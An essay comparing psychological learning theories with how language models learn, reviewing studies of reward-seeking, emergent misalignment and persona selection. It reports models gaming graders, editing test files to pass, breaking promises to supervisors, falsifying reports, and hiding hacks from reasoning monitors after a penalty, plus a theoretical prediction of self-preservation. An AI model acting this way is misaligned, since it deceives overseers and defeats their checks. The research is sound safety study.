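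The Rescorla–Wagner rule can still show how blocking and conditionalisation might work together. In this example, an instruction's meaning and its exact wording are separate cues. They compete with the general tendency to misbehave as predictors of bad behaviour, and training moves the combined strength of all three towards 1. The malicious meaning starts at 0.4, everything else starts at 0, and the cues present share the error equally.

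- With no instruction, the general tendency takes the whole error and ends at 1.
- With a fixed neutral sentence, the tendency and the wording share the error, so the tendency ends at 0.5.
- With paraphrases of the malicious sentence, the meaning leaves an error of 0.6. The meaning and the tendency share it, so the tendency ends at 0.3.
- With one fixed malicious sentence, the meaning, the wording and the tendency share the error of 0.6, so the tendency ends at 0.2.

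The preregistered experiment gave the same order, except that paraphrases did slightly worse than neutral facts. The neutral sentence works here by overshadowing. It takes strength that would otherwise go to the general tendency, and so becomes a trigger. The malicious meaning works by blocking, because it predicts the behaviour from the start. The starting strengths and equal shares are invented, so the match shows only that one simple rule could produce both effects.

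Blocking in people can be explained in the same two ways, by a missing prediction error or by an inference. Lovibond's team found evidence of inference by changing what people believed. The closest test in a language model used Jose and Stastny's documents, which changed the model's stated belief but gave no protection. This favours the prediction-error explanation, at least for that model, but the belief may not have been deep enough for a fair test.

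The analogy fails when a model already has the unwanted trait. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two fully trained cues should both weaken when they appear together. Grant and colleagues found no such weakening when they gave instructions to a model that was already evil. The loss function may explain this, because the push towards the correct word, 1 − p, can shrink to zero but can't become negative. Steering did weaken the trait, possibly because a strong steering vector can push the network's activity too far, so that training has to pull it back.

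## What does reward teach, in people and in models?

In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported that a reward had made children less interested in the activity that earned it. They chose 51 nursery-school children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some were promised a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing pictures. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest got none. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, with no certificates on offer, and observers timed how long each child drew.

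| Group | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 8.6% |
| Surprised with a certificate | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

By the Law of Effect, both groups with certificates should have drawn more afterwards, since drawing had brought them the same reward. Lepper and colleagues explained the difference by what the children concluded about themselves. A child who draws for a promised prize may decide that the prize is why they draw, and so have no reason to draw once it is gone. A child who gets a surprise prize could not have been drawing for it. Psychologists call the loss of interest the overjustification effect. The explanation is close to reframing in inoculation prompting.

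A conditioning theorist could say that the promise acted as a cue. On this account, the children learned to draw when someone offered a certificate, and nobody offered one during free play. This explains why the promised certificate didn't increase drawing, but not why it cut drawing by half. Steven Reiss and Leonard Sushinsky suggested in 1975 that waiting for a prize distracts children and spoils their enjoyment. Their idea fits the finding that the children who expected a certificate drew worse pictures.

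Psychologists then argued for years about how general the effect was. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce people's interest. They found harm mainly when people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, however well they did it. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments and found more harm. Expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them. Surprise rewards had no reliable effect, and praise increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations.

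Part of the disagreement came from the choice of tasks. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had included boring tasks in their averages, where people had little interest to lose. In a 2001 analysis, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko accepted that some rewards reduce interest in enjoyable tasks, but found that rewards can increase interest in boring ones. The two sides still disagreed about rewards for doing a task well. The loss of interest is therefore real but modest, and best established for tangible rewards that people expect for doing something they already enjoy.

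Deci and Ryan explained the pattern by how people interpret a reward. People take praise as a sign that they are good at something, whereas a prize for taking part can look like an attempt to control them. The strength of a reward is not enough to predict its effect, because the same certificate can halve how much a child draws or leave it unchanged.

### Does a network come to want its reward?

The children saw their certificates and could think about why they had got them, whereas a network can be trained with REINFORCE without receiving its reward as input. Some AI researchers nevertheless assumed that a network trained to get reward would end up wanting reward.

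In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so what a network comes to pursue depends on what it was computing when the reward arrived. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Rewarding the robot for picking up trash strengthens this pattern. The pattern doesn't refer to reward, so the robot could go on collecting trash when it is no longer rewarded. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

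After language models became known for reward hacking, some readers thought Turner had been proved wrong. He replied that they had confused finding an unintended way to score well with caring about the score. A model that writes the expected answers into its program so that the tests pass has done the first, but it may not care about the score. To show that it does, researchers would have to offer it a choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that reliably chose the reward and tried to interfere with the reward signal. He pointed to an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gradually encouraged a model to rewrite its own reward function, which it almost never did.

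Turner has given up one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he thought that a network would have learned nothing about reward early in training, when its main goals were forming, so reward was unlikely to become one of them. But a language model has already learned about reward from the text it was pretrained on. If it sometimes reasons about how to get a high score, and this helps it get one, reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

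Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of reward hacking without reward-seeking, and of the reverse. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The agent was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward to pursue. A language model might consider faking its test results and decide against it because a grader would probably notice. It behaves as its developers intended, but only because it is seeking reward.

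### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

A model that has learned from reward may have acquired a reflex set off by certain situations, or a flexible tendency to do whatever brings reward. Suppose a coding assistant says its work fully succeeded when it didn't, and the user objects. An assistant trying to please whoever judges its work should stop making such claims. If the claim is a reflex, the assistant may agree with the objection and then make the same false claim again. Some users describe this reflexive behaviour, while others think the assistants adapt to what they expect a grader to want. The two are hard to tell apart on tasks like those in training, where both lead the assistant to do what earned reward before.

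Psychologists faced the same problem in telling habits from goal-directed actions in rats, and solved it by making the rats dislike the food they had been working for. The equivalent test for a language model is to change what it believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes before it receives any new reward.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, run at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The test used four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

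The team used synthetic-document fine-tuning to change the model's beliefs. Some documents said that the grader, the automatic program that scores the model's code in training, preferred one style, such as single quotation marks. Others said that users preferred the opposite style, such as double quotation marks. The team trained a second copy of the same checkpoint on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles had no effect on whether the code worked. The documents never described a model following anyone's preference, so the model had no such behaviour to imitate.

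The team then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated the gap between them:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model's output follows the grader's preference. For example, if 70% of the first copy's programs used single quotes and 30% of the second's did, the gap would be 40 percentage points. If the model's choice of quotation marks were a fixed habit, the gap would be zero.

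The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting wishes because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early version, each model read about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that read only about the grader might likewise follow the grader's preference because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

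To check the method, the team trained one version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, a second to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the team thinks training had not fully overcome that preference.

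For o3, the team compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law on three points of coding style, using 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among the other three changed much less. If later checkpoints had only learned more from the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on short programming tasks but weaker and less consistent on some others.

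### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy of a checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy read the same claims with the grader and the leaders swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

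| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's dishonesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, since it broke fewer promises than the early one when it thought the grader wanted honesty. It broke promises almost as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. This suggests it already expected graders to reward finished work, although habits from training could also explain this. The gap also grew in a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences.

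These results are hard to explain as a fixed habit, because the two late copies had the same history of reward and differed only in what they had read afterwards. The copies resemble rats that stop pressing a lever once they dislike the food. But the experimenters changed how much the rats wanted the reward, whereas the documents changed what the model believed would earn it. A closer equivalent would be to make a model stop caring about the grader's approval and then test whether it still did what the grader wanted.

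The experiment also doesn't settle Turner's question. Højmark and colleagues count a model as seeking reward if its beliefs about what is rewarded affect what it does, whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the promise test, the model finished its task, so it didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. In one example closer to Turner's test, a late checkpoint was asked for an odd number, but its input also contained a note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The team picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

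Other evidence suggests that models represent their graders internally. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which researchers used probes on the company's model Claude Fable 5 and found that it represented easily exploited environments differently from others. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

Training a model to hack its rewards also seems to make it seek reward more generally. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues put both through their procedure, with documents that didn't mention changing test files. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original.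 For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original.

The study's main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. A null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed what models did. It may also be that only some kinds of reinforcement learning make models seek reward.

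### How selection changes a model

Several recent papers treat reinforcement learning as a kind of selection, as in evolution, with high-scoring kinds of answer becoming more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is how strongly an answer shows some trait, and z̄ is the average over all answers. The number w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and it averages 1. The first term, selection, is the covariance between w and z, which is positive if training favours answers with the trait. The second term covers changes in the trait within an answer, for example when the same text comes to activate the network differently.

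Suppose half of a model's answers are polite (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0). Polite answers happen to be correct more often, so a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of polite answers rises from 50% to 60%. The "hitchhiking" in the title refers to this spread of politeness when the grader checked only whether the answers were correct.

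The paper tests the equation on features of a model's internal activity as it learns to solve maths problems. A feature's initial association with reward was related to whether it later became stronger or weaker, but didn't determine how much it changed. The equation described the changes accurately.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to

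p · A

where p is the share of answers that show the behaviour and A is their average advantage, or how far they score above other answers to the same prompt. A behaviour found in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 gets a push of 0.02. One found in 40% of answers with an advantage of only 0.1 gets a push of 0.04. A common behaviour can therefore spread faster at first than a rare one that earns much more. The developers found that they could predict how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning better from both numbers than from the starting share alone.

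### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

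Suppose training includes 1,000 successful attempts. If they all take place in one environment, all 1,000 can strengthen a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can strengthen each such trick, but all 1,000 can still strengthen a strategy of working out what the grader rewards, because that strategy helps in every environment. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, using a simple mathematical model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is very unlikely at the start.

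But trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety alone gives no reason to expect a model to seek reward instead. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from grading mistakes, because a model that follows the grader scores higher whenever the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is just one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and that inoculation prompting may help good motives compete with them. Højmark and colleagues' results fit the prediction but don't test it, because their experiments didn't vary the number of environments.

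### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating accidentally reached this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

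If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the words would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

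### Is selection on outputs enough?

Selection can explain Google's result without assuming that the model understood the penalty or knew that anyone was reading its reasoning. Thorndike's cats likewise didn't need to understand why licking opened the door. The model's reasoning left some hacks unmentioned from the start. These hacks earned the reward and avoided the penalty, so training would make them more common. For their share to rise from 11.2% to 36.4%, the odds that a hack goes unmentioned must become about 4.5 times as high, which would take about 150 training steps if each step raised the odds by 1%.

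The model might still have known that the grader punished talk of hacking, since a model that had worked this out would also stop mentioning it. Researchers could test whether its silence was a reflex or depended on such a belief by using Højmark and colleagues' method. They would train one copy of the model on documents saying that graders read its reasoning, and another on documents saying that they don't. If the second copy began to mention its hacks again without further training on rewards, the silence would have depended on what the model believed. If both copies stayed equally silent, a reflex would be more likely, provided that both had clearly learned what the documents said.

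Selection also explains why siding with the grader became more common in o3, but not how the model does it. The model became more inclined to use information about the grader, including information it had only read and had never been rewarded for using, which a reflex tied to particular tasks can't explain.

Associations might still be enough. The documents could link the grader with single quotation marks, and reinforcement learning could link writing code with the grader. Writing code would then prompt single quotation marks through two links, much as two links may stop a rat from pressing a lever for food it dislikes. A stricter test would compare documents stating that the grader rewards single quotation marks with documents stating that it punishes them. Simple associations would make the style more common in both cases, whereas a model that had learned what the grader rewards should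 avoid the style when the grader punishes it.

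## Do machine learners need a third theory?

Language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned, as if they had stored a one-way link, which fits a behaviourist theory. But what they learn from insecure code depends on why the user in the training examples wanted it, which fits a semantic theory better. Subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a preference for owls from lists of numbers, fits neither theory well. Some theorists extend one of the old theories to cover all three findings, and others think that machines need a new one.

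### Conditioning is enough

Some behaviourists think language models have vindicated Skinner. He treated thoughts as covert behaviour, which happens inside the body but obeys the same laws as behaviour that others can see. His followers describe a network's output as overt behaviour and the activity of its inner layers as covert behaviour. The prompt is a combination of stimuli, like the light that was on when Skinner's rat could earn food. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so an answer is a chain of responses in which each helps to set off another.

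On this view, training builds up a repertoire of small pieces of behaviour, and a new prompt combines them in a way that may be new. Behaviourists give this reply to Chomsky's point that people constantly produce new sentences. They explain rules similarly. A small model can learn only which words tend to occur together, but a larger one has enough connections to respond to abstract patterns, and training strengthens those responses because they reduce errors more.

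The best evidence for the behaviourist view is that networks learn grammar from examples, without anyone programming the rules. But behaviourists also say that gradient descent carries out the Law of Effect, which is true only of reinforcement learning, since pretraining involves no reward.

A more serious weakness is that the theory mostly explains results after they are known. In the teaching control, a behaviourist can call the user's request a stimulus that limits where the insecure code spreads. But the theory did not predict that mentioning a class would matter more than other changes of wording. Chomsky made the same complaint about Skinner's explanation of why someone says "Dutch" in front of a painting.

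Some behaviourists also think it is futile to look inside a network, because many different structures could produce the same behaviour. The Othello experiment counts against this view. Researchers altered the network's internal record of the board and could then predict its next moves, which they couldn't have done from its training history alone.

The theory predicts that if consequences shape all behaviour, reward should eventually override any values that developers try to build into an AI. It also predicts that a system should learn to keep itself running, because it can't earn rewards when it is switched off. OpenAI's o3 became more likely to side with its grader, which fits the first prediction, but that trend comes from one training run. If a model kept its values through long training that rewarded it for acting against them, that would be evidence against the theory.

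### A modest associationism

Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that the success of AI supports associationism about how learning happens, but not about everything a learner can do afterwards. His argument applies to people only if AI systems turn out to be useful models of human learning.

His main evidence is that one method, supervised learning, works for very different tasks. The system learns by reducing the error between its guess and a target, and engineers have found ways to get targets without having someone label every example. For a language model, the target is the next word. For an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.

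Chess is harder because a player finds out only at the end whether the game was won, and not which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning handles this by predicting how promising each position is, using the predictions for later positions as targets. In all these cases the system learns gradually from graded errors, as associationists thought animals do. Rothschild sees this as the answer to the old objection that such learning is too weak to produce structured thought.

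He also distinguishes how a model is trained from how it works once trained. A model that reasons through a problem step by step doesn't seem to be following associations, but slow, error-driven training can produce such a model. If so, evidence about how a model learned is weak evidence about how it thinks, and vice versa.

The argument's weakness is that error correction never works alone. An image-recognition network is built to treat every small area of a picture in the same way, and language models rely on attention. Classical associationism did not allow for such structures. Rothschild accepts this, and notes that ordinary deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations without special help. Associationism is then reduced to a claim about the learning rule, and the same rule can train networks that end up with very different contents.

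The philosopher Cameron Buckner emphasises the structures more. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), he defends an empiricism in which the mind starts with general faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, but without knowledge of particular subjects. He compares these faculties to the parts of modern AI systems. Rothschild agrees that the same methods work across many subjects, but doesn't think this shows that humans start without biases about particular subjects. Infants may still be born with expectations about number, space or what other people are trying to do.

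Buckner's view implies that adding general faculties should improve AI more than adding built-in knowledge of a subject. Rothschild's view implies that progress on a task should come when someone finds a way to give graded feedback on it. A system that mastered a new kind of task without any such feedback, in training or in a related task, would count against his view.

### Links that carry propositions

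Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people learn associations by reasoning. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009) argued that this set up a false choice, because links and propositions belong to different levels of description. Reasoning needs some physical basis, and a network of links could plausibly provide it. An engineer can likewise describe the same computer by its currents or by the program it is running. Murphy (2009) made a related criticism, that the propositional theory is a useful guide to research but doesn't describe the learning process.

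In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied a network that shows how this could work, building on an earlier version by David Rumelhart. The network receives the name of a plant or animal and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and has to produce the right properties, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It starts with small random weights and learns by correcting its errors, without being told how to group the items.

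At first the network represents all the items in much the same way. It then separates plants from animals, later birds from fish, and finally canaries from robins. Children seem to learn some concepts in this order too. People with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, tend to lose the finer distinctions first.

Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli later worked out why, using a simpler network with two layers of weights. Let u be how strongly the network has learned a distinction, and s the strength it will reach in the end. Each small step of training changes u by about

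Δu = 2ηu(s − u)

The part in brackets is an error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but here it is multiplied by u because each layer can learn only from what the other layer passes on. The network therefore learns a distinction slowly at first. It learns faster if s is large, and s is larger when more items and properties follow the distinction.

Suppose the items are a robin, a canary, an oak and a pine. All of them grow, the birds move, the trees have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between birds and trees then has a strength of about 1.73, and the distinction between the robin and the canary has a strength of 1. If u starts at 0.001 for both, the network gets halfway to the broad distinction in a little over 60% of the time it needs for the fine one. In a network with only one layer of weights, u would change by η(s − u) and both distinctions would reach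 the halfway point together, so the order depends on the hidden layer as well as on error correction.

Partway through training, the network also wrongly treats the pine as having leaves, because the other plants do, and corrects this only later. The training data never paired the pine with leaves, so the network isn't repeating an association from the data. Its representation of the pine is false in the way a belief can be false, although the network consists entirely of weighted links.

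This doesn't settle the argument between the two theories, because both sides can accept it. Mitchell and colleagues replied that their approach is compatible with neuroscience, so they too expect something physical to carry out the reasoning. If links can carry any proposition, the levels view alone doesn't predict which propositions a learner will form. It becomes useful when it comes with a particular network, because the links then predict the order in which concepts appear and the mistakes the learner makes along the way. A theory that mentions only propositions gives no reason to expect a learner to believe for a while that the pine has leaves.

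### Learning what kind of character to be

In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay written for Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas. The model is trained to predict text, and to continue a novel, a speech or an argument on a web forum, it helps to know what kind of person is speaking. They argue that later training mostly refines one of these personas, the Assistant that users talk to.

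According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Characters who would have given that answer become more likely, and characters who would have answered differently become less likely. The calculation is the same as in the number game, with kinds of character in place of rules:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

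Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious and a 99% chance that it is helpful. A user asks for ordinary code, and the answer contains a hidden security flaw. If a malicious assistant would do this half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time, the flawed answer is 50 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a helpful one, before taking the starting odds into account. The odds of malice rise from 1:99 to 50:99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 34%.

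Now suppose the user asks for flawed code to show a class. Both kinds of assistant would probably provide it, say 90% of the time. Because the flawed code is equally likely from either, it is no evidence of malice, and the chance of malice stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, which they compare to having a child play a bully in a school play. The child learns to act rather than to bully.

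Some evidence suggests that the characters exist before the later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activity that represent personality traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions in Qwen2.5-14B that separated reckless speakers from careful ones before the model had any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions while the model trained on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but blocking random directions made almost no difference. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions matter only for the wider misalignment.

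### Saying what the model knows is false

The persona theory can also explain why some harmless training data makes a model misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on wrong but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. In arithmetic, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on slightly wrong solutions, and to more than 60% after training on absurd ones. An honest person can make a small mistake, but someone who gives an absurd answer to an easy sum is more likely to be lying or joking.

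A conditioning theorist has a simple alternative explanation, which is that absurd answers surprise the model more and so produce larger errors and larger weight changes, which are more likely to affect other behaviour. To test the role of belief more directly, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent facts that the model already believed and taught it a false version of each in two ways. One set of training data only asserted the falsehood, while the other described a world in which it was true, including its consequences. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the models trained this way came to represent the false version as true.

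This favours belief as the explanation, because both methods taught the same falsehood and neither set of data contained harmful content. But the two sets also differed in wording, and a coherent story may produce less prediction error than a bare falsehood. An experiment that matched them for prediction error would better separate its effect from that of belief.

### Problems for the persona theory

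Taken literally, the Bayesian calculation greatly overestimates how quickly training changes the model. With the numbers above, five pieces of flawed code would make malice more than three million times as likely as helpfulness. But when Betley's team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, only 6% of its answers to their wider set of questions were misaligned. Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that examples from one source are not independent evidence, and that a malicious assistant often hides its malice. With those qualifications, though, the theory can't yet predict how much misalignment a given set of examples will cause. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is nothing more than updating on evidence.

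Nadaf tested the theory's account of the teaching control more directly. As the theory predicts, the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than a first step on the same code with an educational request. But the difference was about 7% of the effect that both had in common, and a first step on ordinary conversation raised the probability more than either. After 375 steps, the models' answers didn't show the expected difference. 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after educational code. Nadaf used only one model, in which insecure code has little effect, so this doesn't overturn the original result with GPT-4o.

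If training examples are evidence about character, bad behaviour in several subjects should be better evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one. An account based only on separate habits gives less reason to expect this. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. The model then gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% when the data all came from one subject. The difference could be due to chance, and more sensitive measurements of probability gave mixed results, so the prediction still needs a better test.

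Harmful training may damage a model's ability to play characters, as well as changing which one it plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. GPT-4o normally gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also answered less consistently when playing the same person again. Selecting a darker Assistant wouldn't by itself explain this, because the model should still be able to play the other people as before.

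The format of the training data matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The persona theory can explain this, since a document about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is one. But Marks and colleagues also attribute many strange mistakes to a model trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly, and if they can always say this, few mistakes will count against the theory.

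They also describe a result that is harder to fit in. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a task it liked, and tails one it disliked. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant wasn't speaking, yet its preferences seemed to affect the text. The model that Sonnet 4.5 was trained from showed no such bias in similar tests, so later training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns.

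### No guarantee of systematic thought

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. A network can learn to represent both thoughts, but it could equally have learned to represent only one. They concluded that a theory of weighted connections doesn't explain why human thought is systematic.

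The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued that symbols and rules don't guarantee systematicity either. He imagined a machine that builds sentences from symbols for people and relations, but whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". The machine isn't systematic, even though its sentences have parts and their meaning depends on those parts.

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* that reinforcement learning inherited behaviourism's neglect of internal structure, and that deep learning inherited the cognitive psychologists' difficulty in observing or measuring the representations inside a mind. Engineers then add fixes, such as having a model write out its reasoning. They compare these fixes to Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy had to add a special assumption to explain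 why Mercury and Venus always appear near the sun, whereas in Copernicus's system this follows from their orbits being smaller than the earth's.

They propose a design called ReSynth, which keeps reasoning, purpose and memory in separate parts. The reasoning part would work out the constraints that govern something, such as the grammar of a sentence, and could then produce every arrangement that satisfies them. But Aizawa's objection applies here too. If the system concluded from its examples that only John can love, "Mary loves John" would break a constraint and never appear. ReSynth needs to find the right constraints, and its design doesn't ensure that it will. It is also only a proposal, with no experiments to show that it works.

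Eponon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment as evidence that current systems fall short. In it, models that could solve competition problems failed to link two primary-school sums. Later results in mathematics make this evidence look dated. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote full proofs. The problems were new, and each proof had to link many steps. A system that could only repeat or slightly vary its training text would be unlikely to do this.

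Eponon and colleagues also cite models' difficulty with ARC, a set of puzzles in which the player must work out unfamiliar rules. However, in December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first version, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The model had trained on public ARC puzzles, and a follower of Aizawa could call this training another assumption like Ptolemy's. But the test puzzles were new to the model, and both scores are far too high for a system that can't recombine what it knows.

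These successes show that current designs can reason systematically. They don't refute the much weaker claim that nothing in the designs guarantees it, but by the same standard, nothing about neurons and their connections guarantees that people will think systematically. Eponon and colleagues concede that systematicity may not be necessary for the kinds of intelligence that matter most, and call its importance an empirical bet.

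Their argument would be useful in practice if it predicted where models fail. A model without the guarantee should sometimes solve one problem but fail at another that rearranges the same parts and is no harder. Researchers could test this by swapping the roles of the objects in problems a model has solved and checking its new answers by computer. The reversal curse is not quite such a case. A model that can't recall who composed a piece can still understand a sentence that names the composer, so it lacks a fact rather than the ability to think it.
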